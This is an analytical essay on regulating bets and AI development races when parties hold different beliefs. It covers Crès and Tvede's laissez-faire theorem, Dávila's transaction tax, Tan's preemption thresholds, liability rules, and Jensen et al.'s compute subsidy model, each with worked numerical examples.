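Crès and Tvede prove that laissez-faire, or banning nothing, is the only policy that meets their three requirements, so a regulator who bans bets also has to justify violating at least one of them.

They call these requirements unanimity (allow trades among people who share the same beliefs), merge-proofness of autarky (allow several such trades as a package) and independence of irrelevant trade (allow either part of a permitted package alone).

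Their figures for Ann, Bill, Cai and Djal show how two insurance deals can turn into the oil bet. Cai and Djal want insurance because each would be nearly penniless at one of the two oil prices.

| Person | Chance of expensive oil | Wealth before, if expensive / if cheap | Wealth after, if expensive / if cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | $1 / $1 | $2 / $0 |
| Cai | 2/3 | $2 / $0.10 | $1 / $1.10 |
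| Bill | 1/3 | $1 / $1 | $0 / $2 |
| Djal | 1/3 | $0.10 / $2 | $1.10 / $1 |

Cai pays Ann $1 if oil is expensive, and Ann pays Cai $1 if it is cheap. Djal buys the opposite insurance from Bill. By unanimity and merge-proofness, the regulator must allow the two deals as a package.

But suppose the clearing house instead records Bill paying Ann $1 if oil is expensive and Ann paying Bill $1 if it is cheap, with Cai and Djal making the opposite exchange. Everybody ends up with the same money as before. The package now consists of the oil bet and an unrelated insurance deal, so by independence of irrelevant trade, the regulator must allow the bet on its own.

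The proof for other trades works the same way. Crès and Tvede invent a partner for each trader who shares the trader's belief and badly needs whatever the trader is giving up. The regulator must allow each pair's deal, and then all the deals together. The original traders' payments add up to zero, so the partners' payments do too. The combined deals therefore amount to the original trade plus a separate trade among the partners. Leaving out the partners leaves only the original trade, which the regulator must allow whatever beliefs led to it.

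Judging each recorded trade separately wouldn't help much. The regulator would ban Ann's trade with Bill but allow her trade with Cai, even though both trades would leave her with the same claims. Crès and Tvede point out that traders would then waste time looking for partners who would let them avoid the rule.

### The condition a regulator could give up

Crès and Tvede expect defenders of regulation to reject merge-proofness. The no-betting and unanimity Pareto tests violate only that condition, and they do so because the package of insurance deals fails both tests.

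They defend merge-proofness by imagining many pairs like Ann and Cai and a single pair like Bill and Djal. Nearly everybody in the economy agrees, and the one pair that doesn't has no dealings with the rest. Yet a regulator who gave up merge-proofness could block everyone's trades because of that pair.

Crès and Tvede also give an argument for the other side. Two people must each decide whether to take a pink pill. One choice will save whoever makes it and the other will kill them, but the two disagree about which is which. If only one of them tells the regulator their plan, the regulator has no grounds to object, but if both do, the regulator knows that one of them will die. Crès and Tvede still resist concluding that the regulator should step in, for the same reason they wouldn't have the state intervene over religious observance.

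Another of their examples, simplified here, makes a stronger case against merge-proofness. Two people consider a deal that raises their combined welfare by 1 if oil is expensive and lowers it by 2 if oil is cheap. Both want the deal because they believe expensive oil is more than twice as likely as cheap oil. Another pair has the opposite belief and wants the opposite deal. If both deals go ahead, the four people lose 1 in total whether oil is expensive or cheap. A regulator who used the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights would allow either deal alone but ban the two together.

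Whether that ban is reasonable depends on the regulator's job. A regulator responsible for total welfare has good reason to prevent a guaranteed loss, but one whose job is to stop traders from exploiting each other has no reason to intervene, because neither pair has done anything to the other.

The belief-neutral criterion can also violate independence of irrelevant trade. Suppose a bet leaves one pair of traders worse off by a total of 1 whatever happens, and an unrelated deal leaves another pair better off by a total of 2 whatever happens. The bet fails the criterion on its own, but the two trades pass as a package because their combined gain is 1. Here it is sensible to separate the trades and ban only the bet.

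### Replies to Duffie

Duffie defends the right of informed, consenting people to bet. According to Crès and Tvede, Duffie also argues that an observer can't distinguish people with different beliefs from people who share a belief but value money differently in different circumstances. The two versions of rival B in the first section illustrate this difficulty.

Crès and Tvede answer a possible criticism of their theorem by assuming that beliefs and tastes can be separated. They still arrive at laissez-faire, so their reply doesn't help anyone who wants to regulate.

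Dávila offers two arguments for regulation. He argues first that a share has only one true distribution of payoffs, so when investors hold different beliefs about it, at most one of those beliefs is right, and a planner needn't respect beliefs that are almost certainly wrong. He also suggests that investors who recognised beforehand that they might disagree by mistake would agree to a tax that corrected their later trades. Someone who regards beliefs as a matter of taste, as Duffie does, would reject the first argument. The second depends on people admitting that they might be mistaken, which a developer confident that its technology is safe may be unwilling to do.

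Duffie also questioned how an enforcement agency could set a policy when some trades are bets and others are useful. Dávila answers that the agency doesn't need to know the motive for any particular trade. In the invented market, 5 shares change hands without a tax, 3 of them for hedging. The best tax reduces total trading to 3 shares. Dávila proves that this holds generally, so the planner can adjust the tax until the total volume of trade equals the volume due to fundamental motives.

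For small taxes, he estimates the best rate by dividing the non-fundamental share of trading by the percentage fall in volume per percentage point of tax. A French tax of 0.2% reduced trading by about 20%, or 100% per point. If 30% of trading is non-fundamental, the best tax is roughly 0.3%, or 0.37% in his full model.

The 30% is the weakest part of this calculation. A study of investors' portfolios left 60% of the variation in their holdings unexplained, and Dávila takes the midpoint between zero and that figure. At 10% the best tax would be about 0.1%, and at 60% it would be 1.05%. The calculation still makes progress on Duffie's practical objection, because a regulator can study how much of a market's trading is betting without deciding which traders are right.

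### A tax on speed

The same approach only partly works for the race. In another calculation based on the running example, suppose a regulator taxes going fast, spends the revenue on the public and counts it in the total. B stops going fast once the tax is above 38, its gain from going fast against a fast rival. A continues until the tax is above 55, its gain from going fast against a slow rival.

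| Tax on going fast | Who goes fast | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 | A and B | 96 − 500p |
| Between 38 and 55 | Only A | 98 − 500p |
| Above 55 | Neither | 80 |

A tax between 38 and 55 raises the total by 2 under every belief, because only one rival then pays the cost of going fast. A planner who counts both rivals' interests equally can recommend it over no tax without a view on the risk, though B would need compensation for dropping out. But the planner needs a view on p to decide whether to raise the tax above 55 and stop A as well, which is worthwhile only if p is above 3.6%. The market has 40 shares to allocate whatever the tax is, whereas a tax on speed changes the probability that there will be a prize.

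Dávila's planner could use one policy for trading and another for investment, but rivals in a race may be unable to separate their bet from the development. For example, the overconfident rivals both put the risk at 5%, but each give themselves a 70% chance of winning. Their race is equivalent to developing fast and sharing the prize equally, plus a bet of 50 on who comes first.

Developing fast and sharing the prize is worth 35.5 to each rival, less than the 40 from pacing, so neither wants it. Each rival values the bet at another 19 by its own estimate, which brings the value of the race to 54.5. A judge who applied the no-betting test to each part separately would reject the shared project because neither rival wants it, and the bet because it only moves the prize between them. Yet the race as a whole passes the test, because both rivals want it and would still want it under some shared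 belief. Crès and Tvede's conditions don't exclude this result, since those conditions concern unrelated trades between separate groups of people.

Bundling also matters to judges who average the rivals' beliefs. When each rival thinks that only the other's system is dangerous, averaging their overall risk estimates gives a lower figure than separately averaging their beliefs about who will come first and how dangerous each system is. If each rival gives the other a 30% chance of coming first and the other's system a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the overall estimates average 3%, but averaging the separate beliefs gives 5%. A judge whose limit lies between those figures would allow the race under the first method and stop it under the second.

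## A race to deploy first when ruin is shared

In the running example, B goes fast against a fast rival because going slow would expose it to the same loss of 200. Subtracting the value of going slow from the value of going fast cancels this loss and leaves 50(1 − p) − 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a model around this subtraction. In the May 2026 revision, Tan also compares the race with what a social planner would choose.

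Tan's two rivals are states, and each decides when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The value of the prize, V, drifts and fluctuates at random, much as a share price does. The chance that a system is safe, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here λ measures how fast researchers learn. A rival that deploys immediately is almost certain to cause ruin, and each further year of research helps less than the one before.

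### The leader and the follower

Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost of I. The other rival becomes the follower and receives a share S of the prize, which is zero if the winner takes everything. If the system is unsafe, each of them loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the expected loss from ruin, and it is the same for both. A rival that expects the other to deploy can't escape this loss by waiting, so it compares only the rest of the two payoffs. It prefers to lead when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. Dividing through gives the preemption threshold, the smallest prize worth rushing for:

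V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D, the damage from a catastrophe, doesn't appear in this formula, so doubling it would leave both rivals just as willing to deploy first. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace and avoids the loss from war. That loss counts in full against attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Although the size of the loss cancels, the probability of ruin still matters because a less safe system is less likely to deliver the prize. A lower π therefore raises the prize a rival needs before it will rush. If deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything, a rival that is sure its system is safe will rush for any prize above 10, while one that expects ruin half the time will rush only for a prize above 20. A Lowy Institute commentary that applies the argument to Washington and Beijing therefore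 goes too far when it concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk.

The cancellation also depends on the rival being ready to deploy. If nobody else can, waiting means no catastrophe, and a developer should deploy only if its own expected payoff is above zero. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives Tan's survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

When D is large, this threshold is higher than the preemption threshold. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a rival facing a prize in that range will deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

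For example, suppose I is 10, D is 100, S is zero and a rival thinks its system has a 70% chance of being safe. These numbers are invented, and the calculations with them in the rest of the section don't come from Tan's paper. If the prize is 40, the rival expects to lose 12 by leading and 30 by following. So it leads, although it would prefer that nobody deployed.

Tan's Proposition 3, on how the region grows with D, has a sign error. The gap that grows is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, not the reverse. In the example, this gap is about 43, and it doubles if D doubles. The preemption threshold doesn't change with D, so a larger D makes nobody keener to deploy, but it widens the range of prizes for which the winner regrets that there was a race.

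Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. So the result doesn't depend on how Tan models the moment of deployment.

### Whose estimate the planner uses

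Tan's planner adds the two payoffs together. The prize now counts once however the rivals share it, and the loss from ruin counts twice:

πV − 2(1 − π)D − I

The planner approves of deployment when this total is above zero, which gives a third threshold:

V = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

Tan shows that a winner-take-all race leads to deployment at prizes below this level whenever ruin is possible. Even a leader that deploys only when it expects to gain deploys too soon by the planner's standard, because it ignores the follower's loss.

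The formula contains a single π. Tan doesn't say whose estimate it is, and the estimates he cites differ. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20%. With I at 10 and D at 100, the planner's threshold is about 21 at a 5% risk and 62.5 at a 20% risk.

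Suppose that A thinks any system deployed now would be safe with probability 0.95, and B thinks 0.70. Their disagreement is about the technology, so each applies its figure to both systems. If the winner takes everything, the thresholds are as follows:

| Threshold | Formula | With A's estimate | With B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / π | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| Survival | (I + (1 − π)D) / π | 15.8 | 57.1 |
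| Planner's | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 21.1 | 100 |

Disagreement barely affects the first row, which determines how the rivals behave, but it makes a nearly fivefold difference to the last, which determines how a planner judges them. The planner's verdict therefore depends on the size of the prize:

| Prize | Planner's total with A's estimate | Planner's total with B's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
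| 18 | −2.9 | −57.4 | Premature under both |
| 60 | 37 | −28 | Split |
| 150 | 122.5 | 35 | Approved under both |

The total is again linear in the risk, so checking it at the rivals' two estimates is enough. With a prize of 18, deployment is belief-neutral inferior to never deploying. With a prize of 60, the verdict changes at a risk of ruin of about 19%, so an outsider needs to know whether the true risk is above or below that.

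At a prize of 18, the outsider condemns a deployment that A might welcome. If A leads, it expects to gain 2.1 by its own estimate, but by that same estimate B loses 5, which is more than A gains. The popular picture of a race that even the winner regrets applies only to prizes between 14.3 and 15.8, where both rivals would rush to deploy although each expected to be worse off, even as the leader, than if nobody had deployed. This range is narrow because A is fairly optimistic. If neither rival knew beforehand which would lead, and each thought its chances were even, both would oppose the race at any prize below 21.

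### Deploying later

Tan's planner compares deploying only with never deploying, so the threshold marks the point at which deploying becomes better than never deploying. This comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of testing the system for another year before deploying it, even though Tan describes the planner as choosing a deployment time and more research makes the system safer in his model.

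This omission doesn't affect the verdict at 18, because deploying today can't be the best choice if it is worse than never deploying. A verdict in favor of deploying today is less secure, because waiting might be better still. Suppose the prize is 150 and further testing would halve the risk under either estimate, but the delay would reduce the value of the whole result by 10%. By A's estimate, deploying now is worth 122.5 and deploying later is worth about 118. By B's estimate, deploying now is worth 35 and deploying later is worth about 79. Both rivals prefer deploying to never deploying, but A would deploy now and B would wait.

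*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a two-period model in which a developer can release a system immediately, test it for one period and then decide, or never release it. The planner has the same three options. The test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a danger. If the developer releases an unsafe system in the first period, the system does its harm at once and the developer withdraws it.

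An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose a safe system is worth 2 to society in each period, an unsafe one does 20 of harm, and the test detects 80% of unsafe systems. With u for the chance that the system is unsafe, the options are worth:

Release now: 4(1 − u) − 20u

Test first: 2(1 − u) − 4u

Releasing now is best when u is below 11.1%, testing first is best between 11.1% and 33.3%, and never releasing is best above 33.3%. A planner who compared only releasing now with never releasing would approve an immediate release up to 16.7%, and so would wrongly skip testing when u is between 11.1% and 16.7%.

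At A's 5% risk, the planner would release now, and at B's 30%, the planner would test first. Without the testing option, the planner would choose a ban at B's estimate. Testing first loses 1.1 if A is right and gains 3.4 if B is right. Adding the testing option lowers the stakes of the dispute without settling it.

Choi and colleagues assume in their model that developers can withdraw a dangerous system before it does more harm, which gives early release some value as an experiment. That assumption may suit a system that gives bad medical advice or opens a security hole, but it doesn't suit one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the experiment.

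### Liability and a shared prize

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the payoffs as they were. He proposes two ways of changing them.

Under the first policy, a regulator penalizes the leader if its system turns out to be unsafe. The follower doesn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel out when a rival compares leading with following. When the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2D raises the preemption threshold exactly to the planner's threshold. The leader would then lose 3D after a catastrophe, whereas it would have lost D as a follower. The difference is 2D, the same combined loss that the planner counts for the two rivals.

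Since this rule doesn't include π, a regulator could set the penalty at 200 in the example without knowing how dangerous the system is. But each rival would still use its own estimate of the danger to decide whether to deploy. A would deploy for any prize above 21, and B only for a prize above 100. If the prize were 60, A would deploy, and B would consider the result a disaster. The penalty makes A take B's losses into account, but it doesn't change A's optimism about how likely they are.

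Another difficulty is that nobody would be left to collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe. Tan proposes that the developer put up money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. However, his formula still multiplies the penalty by the chance of ruin. If an uncertified developer is certain to forfeit the money, the amount that reproduces the planner's threshold is 2(1 − π)D, which is 10 by A's estimate and 60 by B's. So the regulator can set the penalty without estimating π only if the penalty is due solely when catastrophe occurs, and it couldn't collect that penalty after extinction. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral on the scale of 2D, and thinks the rule is most useful for serious accidents that people survive.

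Choi and colleagues also find a liability rule that doesn't require knowing the probability of harm. For a single developer, they set liability at the total harm multiplied by the developer's profit as a fraction of the total benefit. If society gains twice what the developer does, the developer should pay for half the harm. Charging for all of it would discourage releases that are worthwhile for society. With two competing firms, the regulator would also have to reduce the advantage of being first.

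Not knowing what developers believe can itself be a problem for a regulator. Choi and colleagues report work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, also from 2026, in which developers and regulators disagree about how much harm AI will do to society. An ordinary tax on harm fails in that case because the regulator can't observe the developers' beliefs. The three economists recommend separate rules for experiments and for public release.

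Tan's second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to distribute the profits of advanced AI. The follower's share needs to be at least:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This is 25% by A's estimate and about 43% by B's, so the rivals would also disagree when negotiating shares. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the loss from delay is limited and the loss from ruin may not be. Here that means acting on B's estimate. But a 43% share would stop A from deploying for any prize below about 74, although by A's estimate deployment is worthwhile for the two rivals together for any prize above 21.

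An equal split would make the preemption threshold infinite. Tan counts this as closing the suicide region. But neither rival would then want to lead, even with a system both knew to be safe, because the follower would get the same half of the prize without paying I. Choi and colleagues find a related problem in their own model, where firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's release at no cost.

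Tan also considers monitoring. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can use the survival threshold and take its time. But a laggard would also learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and might then rush to deploy an unfinished system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

### Each rival trusts its own system

A and B have so far disagreed about the technology as a whole. Tan also considers rivals who each think their own system is the safer one. He reads public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as developers justifying their speed by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. These statements are weak evidence of what the developers believe, since a developer that only wanted to win would also have reason to make them.

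With S at zero, the leader's payoff now depends on its own system's chance of being safe, π_self, while the follower's depends on the rival's, π_rival:

Leader: π_self·V − (1 − π_self)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π_rival)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the incentive to lead:

π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The loss from ruin no longer cancels out completely. The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the harm a rival thinks it prevents by deploying first. Suppose each rival puts its own system's chance of being safe at 0.9 and the other's at 0.6. With D at 100, the premium is 30, which exceeds the cost of 10, so each would try to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

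A larger D now makes the rivals more willing to rush. If D were 20, each would rush for any prize above 4.4. If each thought the other's system as safe as its own, the prize would have to exceed 11.1. If D were 30, any prize above 1.1 would be enough. A rival therefore has more reason to race the more it fears a catastrophe and the less it trusts the other.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten people but not to end the race, would have little effect by itself and might speed up rivals who distrust each other. He treats the accident as information about the size of D, but it would probably also change how safe people thought the systems were. If it convinced each rival that its own system was no safer than the other's, the premium would disappear.

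A and B may agree on the risk of the race even though they disagree about both systems. Suppose each has an even chance of deploying first. A puts the risk of ruin at 10% if its own system is deployed first and 40% if B's is, so it estimates that the race carries a 25% chance of ruin. B reverses the two figures and also gets 25%. An outsider who gives B's estimates a weight of w and A's a weight of 1 − w would put the risk from A's system at 10% + 30% × w and the risk from B's at 40% − 30% × w. These average 25% for every w, so the outsider can state the risk of the race without deciding whose system is safer.

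That is enough for a verdict. The planner's total for the race is:

0.75V − 2 × 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 0.75V − 60

If the prize is below 80, the race is worse than never deploying under every weighted average of the two beliefs. At a prize of 60, the race now has an expected total of −15, whereas the planner had no answer at that prize when A and B disagreed about the technology in general.

The rivals may still want to race. Each thinks its own system would deliver the prize 90% of the time, so it values the race at 0.45V − 30, which is positive for any prize above 66.7. If the prize is between 66.7 and 80, both prefer the race to no deployment, though their combined expected gain is negative under every weighted average of their beliefs. At 70, each expects to gain 1.5, but the combined figure is −7.5. As with the duel, their agreement is spurious. Each gives itself a 45% chance of collecting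 the prize, which adds up to 90%, but the chance that anybody collects it is only 75%.

The outsider can't say which rival should stop. If only one were going to deploy, A's beliefs would favour A and B's would favour B, and the risk would be 10% or 40% depending on who was right.

### Drivers who expect to be spared

Brunnermeier and colleagues use the same kind of partial agreement to defend seat-belt laws. In their example, drivers agree on the accident rate, but each is certain of avoiding an accident. Wearing a seat belt imposes a nuisance c and prevents damage d in an accident, so nobody wears one voluntarily. The example is extreme, but they cite survey evidence that fewer than 15% of American motorists would wear a belt without a law.

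Suppose there are 1,000 drivers, 5% of them will have an accident, the damage from each accident is $10,000, and the nuisance of a law preventing that damage is worth $200 per driver. The drivers will lose $500,000 in total without the law, or bear a nuisance worth $200,000 with it. Every driver accepts both totals, and so would anyone who took a weighted average of their beliefs. The law is therefore an improvement under every reasonable belief whenever the nuisance per driver is less than the accident rate multiplied by the damage, even though each driver expects to avoid an accident and so to lose $200 by the law. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest a similar argument for making banks hold capital against losses, if banks agree on how often banks fail but each expects to survive.

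No driver believes their seat-belt law is ideal, because each thinks that at least his own belt is unnecessary. The ideal policy would put belts only on the people who were going to crash, but the drivers disagree about who they are. A planner can defend a rule that covers everyone without having a basis for a more selective one, just as the outsider can reject the race at a prize of 60 without being able to say which system is dangerous.

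Ruin from an AI race would fall on both rivals. When the prize is 60, each rival expects to lose 3 from the race by its own estimates, so each would accept a rule that stopped both of them. A seat belt law is different, because a driver who skips the belt harms only himself, and the law protects him from his own optimism against his will.

The evidence is weaker for AI than for driving. Drivers can learn the accident rate from years of records, whereas the 25% comes from two sets of guesses that happen to have the same average.

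### What breaks the agreement

The result also depends on the numbers being balanced. The first row of the table below repeats the original case, and each other row changes one thing about it.

| Case | Risk of ruin by A's beliefs | Risk of ruin by B's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Each puts its own system at 10% risk and the other's at 40%, with equal odds | 25% | 25% |
| Both think A has a 70% chance of deploying first | 19% | 31% |
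| A says 5% for its own system and 50% for B's, while B says 10% for its own and 20% for A's | 27.5% | 15% |
| Each gives itself a 70% chance of deploying first | 19% | 19% |

When A is the likely leader, the overall risk depends mostly on A's system, and the rivals disagree about how risky that system is. The planner's threshold is then about 59 under A's beliefs and 104 under B's. The outsider can still reject the race at a prize of 50 but can no longer reach a verdict at 60.

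Lopsided claims have a similar effect. The rivals' opinions don't have to mirror each other exactly, but with equal odds of winning, the risks each assigns to the two systems must add up to the same total. A could say 5% for its own system and 45% for B's, and its estimate of the overall risk would still be 25%. If A thinks B a little careless but B thinks A reckless, the totals won't match.

In the last row the rivals agree again, but only because each expects its own safe system to win. This is an instance of Dietrich's indirectly spurious unanimity. Averaging their beliefs with equal weights brings the risk back to 25%.

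The original 25% also holds only for linear averages. An equally weighted geometric average over the four possible outcomes (each rival deploying first, with and without ruin) gives about 21%.

A more basic problem is that weighted averages give all of a rival's beliefs the same weight. An outsider might trust what developers say about their competitors but not what they say about themselves. Accepting only what each rival says about the other puts both systems at a 40% risk, so the race has a 40% chance of ending in ruin, whoever wins. Accepting only what each says about itself makes the risk 10%. Neither figure is a weighted average of the rivals' overall estimates, but an outsider could reasonably accept the 40% figure, since both companies claim to be the careful one. That figure would raise the planner's threshold from 80 to 150.

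## Compute subsidies in a model that declares one rival right

An outsider who has to choose between two rivals' beliefs can do so openly, but a modeler can make the choice less visibly, by letting the players disagree and then calculating the danger with one player's belief. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do this in an early AI race model whose players openly disagree about safety. They ask which developer should get cheaper compute, the computing power needed to build AI, from a government or cloud company that wants to make a disaster less likely.

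Each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so one with 1.5 times its only rival's performance wins 60% of the time. The two outputs are:

Performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

Odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Odds of 4 mean an 80% chance of safety. A measures how effectively compute produces safety, and is unrelated to the rival called A in earlier sections. B does the same for performance. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance rise with extra compute, and θ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every player loses d.

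A has one true value, but the players can hold different beliefs about it. Each chooses its spending based on its own belief and knows what the others believe, as the two rivals do in the running example. The paper calls a player safety-conscious if it thinks A is low, and therefore that safety is expensive.

### Who should get the cheap compute

The paper's Claim 4 covers this disagreement in the case where only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the players' beliefs about A are far enough apart, subsidizing the player who thinks safety is hard leads to a safer outcome than subsidizing the one who thinks it is easy. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the claim with a subsidy that halves the recipient's price of compute.

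Subsidising the cautious player isn't necessarily better than subsidising nobody. In another of the paper's examples, where the players differ in how productively they use compute, giving no subsidy is the safest policy when θ is high. The claim also holds only when the disagreement is large. When it is moderate, subsidising the optimistic player can be safer. The paper doesn't explain this reversal in detail, but in a related case it points to competition, since a subsidy for the careful player can push the other to take less care in order to keep up.

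Claim 4 fails if every player can cause a disaster, whoever wins. The probability of a safe outcome is then the product of the probabilities that each player's system is safe. If one system is 80% safe and the other 50%, the probability of a safe outcome is 40%, whichever player is more likely to win. Helping the careful player win therefore doesn't make a safe outcome more likely by itself, and a subsidy can do so only by changing how much the players spend on safety.

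The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the equilibria. The program repeatedly adjusts each player's spending to the other's until neither wants to change. They test each claim at a finite number of parameter values, chosen to cover the likely cases, and accept it if it holds at all of them. They state that Claim 4 holds "regardless of all other parameter values", but a finite set of tests can't prove that. They acknowledge this and describe their claims as robust observations about the model.

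### Safety measured with one player's belief

In the paper's illustration of Claim 4, the cautious player believes that A is 10 and the optimistic player believes it is higher. The paper labels 10 as the true value and uses it to calculate how safe the outcome is under each subsidy. The optimistic player's belief affects what that player spends but is not used to calculate safety.

To see how much this matters, suppose the optimistic player believes that A is 40. The two players' spending gives them safety odds of 4 and 1 if A is really 10, or 16 and 4 if A is really 40. A subsidy raises the cautious player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Assume for now that it doesn't change either player's safety odds.

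| True value | Cautious player's system | Optimistic player's system | Overall safety at 50% | Overall safety at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10 | 80% safe | 50% safe | 65% | 68% |
| A = 40 | 94.1% safe | 80% safe | 87.1% | 88.5% |

The subsidy raises safety by 3 percentage points if the cautious player is right about A and by 1.4 points if the optimistic player is right. Claim 4 compares subsidising one player with subsidising the other. If subsidising the optimistic player would lower the cautious player's chance of winning to 40%, the two policies would differ in safety by 6 points in the first case and 2.8 points in the second.

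Both players would agree that the cautious player's system is safer. They disagree only about how much safety a given amount of spending produces, and whatever A is, the cautious player's spending gives its system four times the odds of being safe. The optimistic player, for example, thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 94% chance. This makes the case easier than the race in which each rival trusts its own system more than the other's.

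The size of the gain still matters when somebody has to pay for the subsidy. If a disaster would do 1,000 of damage and the subsidy costs 20, the subsidy reduces expected damage by 30 at A = 10 but by only 14 at A = 40. The two players would then disagree about whether to have the subsidy, although both accept that it reduces the risk.

A judge who wants to average the players' beliefs should average the gains rather than the values of A. If the judge thinks the two players are equally likely to be right, the expected gain is about 2.2 points. Setting A to 25, halfway between 10 and 40, gives only 1.9 because safety doesn't rise linearly with A.

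The choice of A matters more as the disagreement grows, and Claim 4 requires a large disagreement. The formulas imply that a player who thinks A is enormous will put almost no compute into safety. If A is really 10, that player's system is almost certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so it matters a great deal which player wins. If the player is right about A, even that tiny amount of compute will make its system almost perfectly safe, and it hardly matters which player wins.

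### Subsidies that change spending

The example above assumed that a subsidy changes only who is likely to win. But a rival can use cheaper compute for performance as well as safety, and a regulator would struggle to control the split. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that although compute can be detected and quantified, safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can also advance it.

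To raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the cautious player needs 50% more performance. If θ is above zero, that extra performance makes its system harder to keep safe. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the player buys no more compute for safety. Its safety odds fall from 4 to about 2.9 if A is 10, and from 16 to about 11.6 if A is 40. Overall safety falls slightly if the cautious player is right and rises slightly if the optimistic player is right.

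The subsidy's effect on safety can also reverse in the other direction. Suppose the cautious player uses some of the subsidy to raise its safety odds, measured at A = 10, from 4 to 5. The optimistic player moves compute from safety to performance to limit its rival's lead, which lowers its own safety odds from 1 to two thirds. The cautious player's chance of winning is still 60%. The subsidy then improves safety if A is 10 and reduces it if A is 40.

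| Effect of the subsidy, besides the cautious player's 60% chance of winning | Change in safety if A = 10 | Change in safety if A = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No change in anyone's safety odds | +3.0 points | +1.4 points |
| Extra performance makes the cautious player's system less safe | −0.4 points | +0.2 points |
| The cautious player buys more safety and its rival buys less | +1.0 points | −0.8 points |

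These spending changes are illustrations, not equilibria of the model. They show that a subsidy's effect can have opposite signs at the two values of A even though everybody agrees on what each player spends. In the last case, the improvement to the cautious player's system matters much less if A is 40, because that system would be very safe anyway, but the optimistic player's cut reduces safety almost as much as it does at the other value of A.

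The belief-neutral criterion requires a verdict to hold under every reasonable belief. If safety is all that counts, the subsidy is an improvement by this criterion in the first case but not in the other two. In the last case, a judge who averaged the two players' beliefs would favor the subsidy only when giving the optimistic player's belief less than about 55% of the weight.

### Results that don't need the true value of A

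Another of the paper's claims depends less on who is right. For identical players, raising everyone's price of compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is above α/β. Higher prices make the players spend less on both performance and safety, and above that level of θ, the loss of performance helps safety more than the loss of safety spending harms it. The condition doesn't include A, and if all the players share the same mistaken belief about A, their odds are all off by the same factor, so the direction of the effect is still right.

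A large enough subsidy to one player can also bring the probability of safety as close to 100% as the principal likes, because the other players can no longer compete and the subsidised player can afford a lot of safety. By the formula for safety, this should work for any value of A above zero, since the odds of safety still rise without limit as compute increases, even if each unit produces less safety than expected. But Jensen and colleagues warn that the result depends on a fixed prize. If better performance were valuable in itself, the player might spend its cheap compute on that instead. The policy also makes one developer the winner, and its rivals might object to that even if it made the outcome safe.

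The players can also differ in d, the loss they expect from a disaster. The paper finds that when they do, it is often safer to subsidise the player who fears disaster less. That player is more tempted to cut corners, and a lead relieves some of that pressure, while the more fearful player won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. The judge doesn't have to decide whose view of d is correct, because d affects the players' choices but doesn't appear in the formula for the probability of a safe outcome.

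These findings would be difficult to use in choosing whom to subsidise. A developer may spend heavily on safety because it thinks safety is hard to achieve or because it thinks a disaster would be especially harmful. It can be better to subsidise that developer in the first case and its rival in the second. The principal in the model can observe the players' characteristics, but a real government would have to rely partly on what developers said. A subsidy for whoever thinks safety is hard would reward developers for exaggerating their worries, while rivals who bargain over a paid slowdown gain by understating theirs.

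### Separating behaviour from scoring

Any race model with disagreement uses the players' beliefs to determine what they do and a belief, possibly one of theirs, to judge how good or bad the result is. To check whether a model's verdict depends on one player being right, a reader can hold fixed the actions the players take under their own beliefs and recalculate the result under each belief that a judge might reasonably hold. In the paper's illustration, this means keeping the spending of players who believe 10 and 40 and measuring safety at both values.

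To judge the race in the running example by the more worried rival's belief, we calculate the race's total payoff at that rival's 20% risk, while each rival still acts on its own belief. This shows how bad the race is if the worried rival is right. It is easy to give both rivals the 20% estimate by accident, but then we would be analysing a different game, in which they might slow down together. That calculation shows how the rivals might behave if the less worried one were persuaded.

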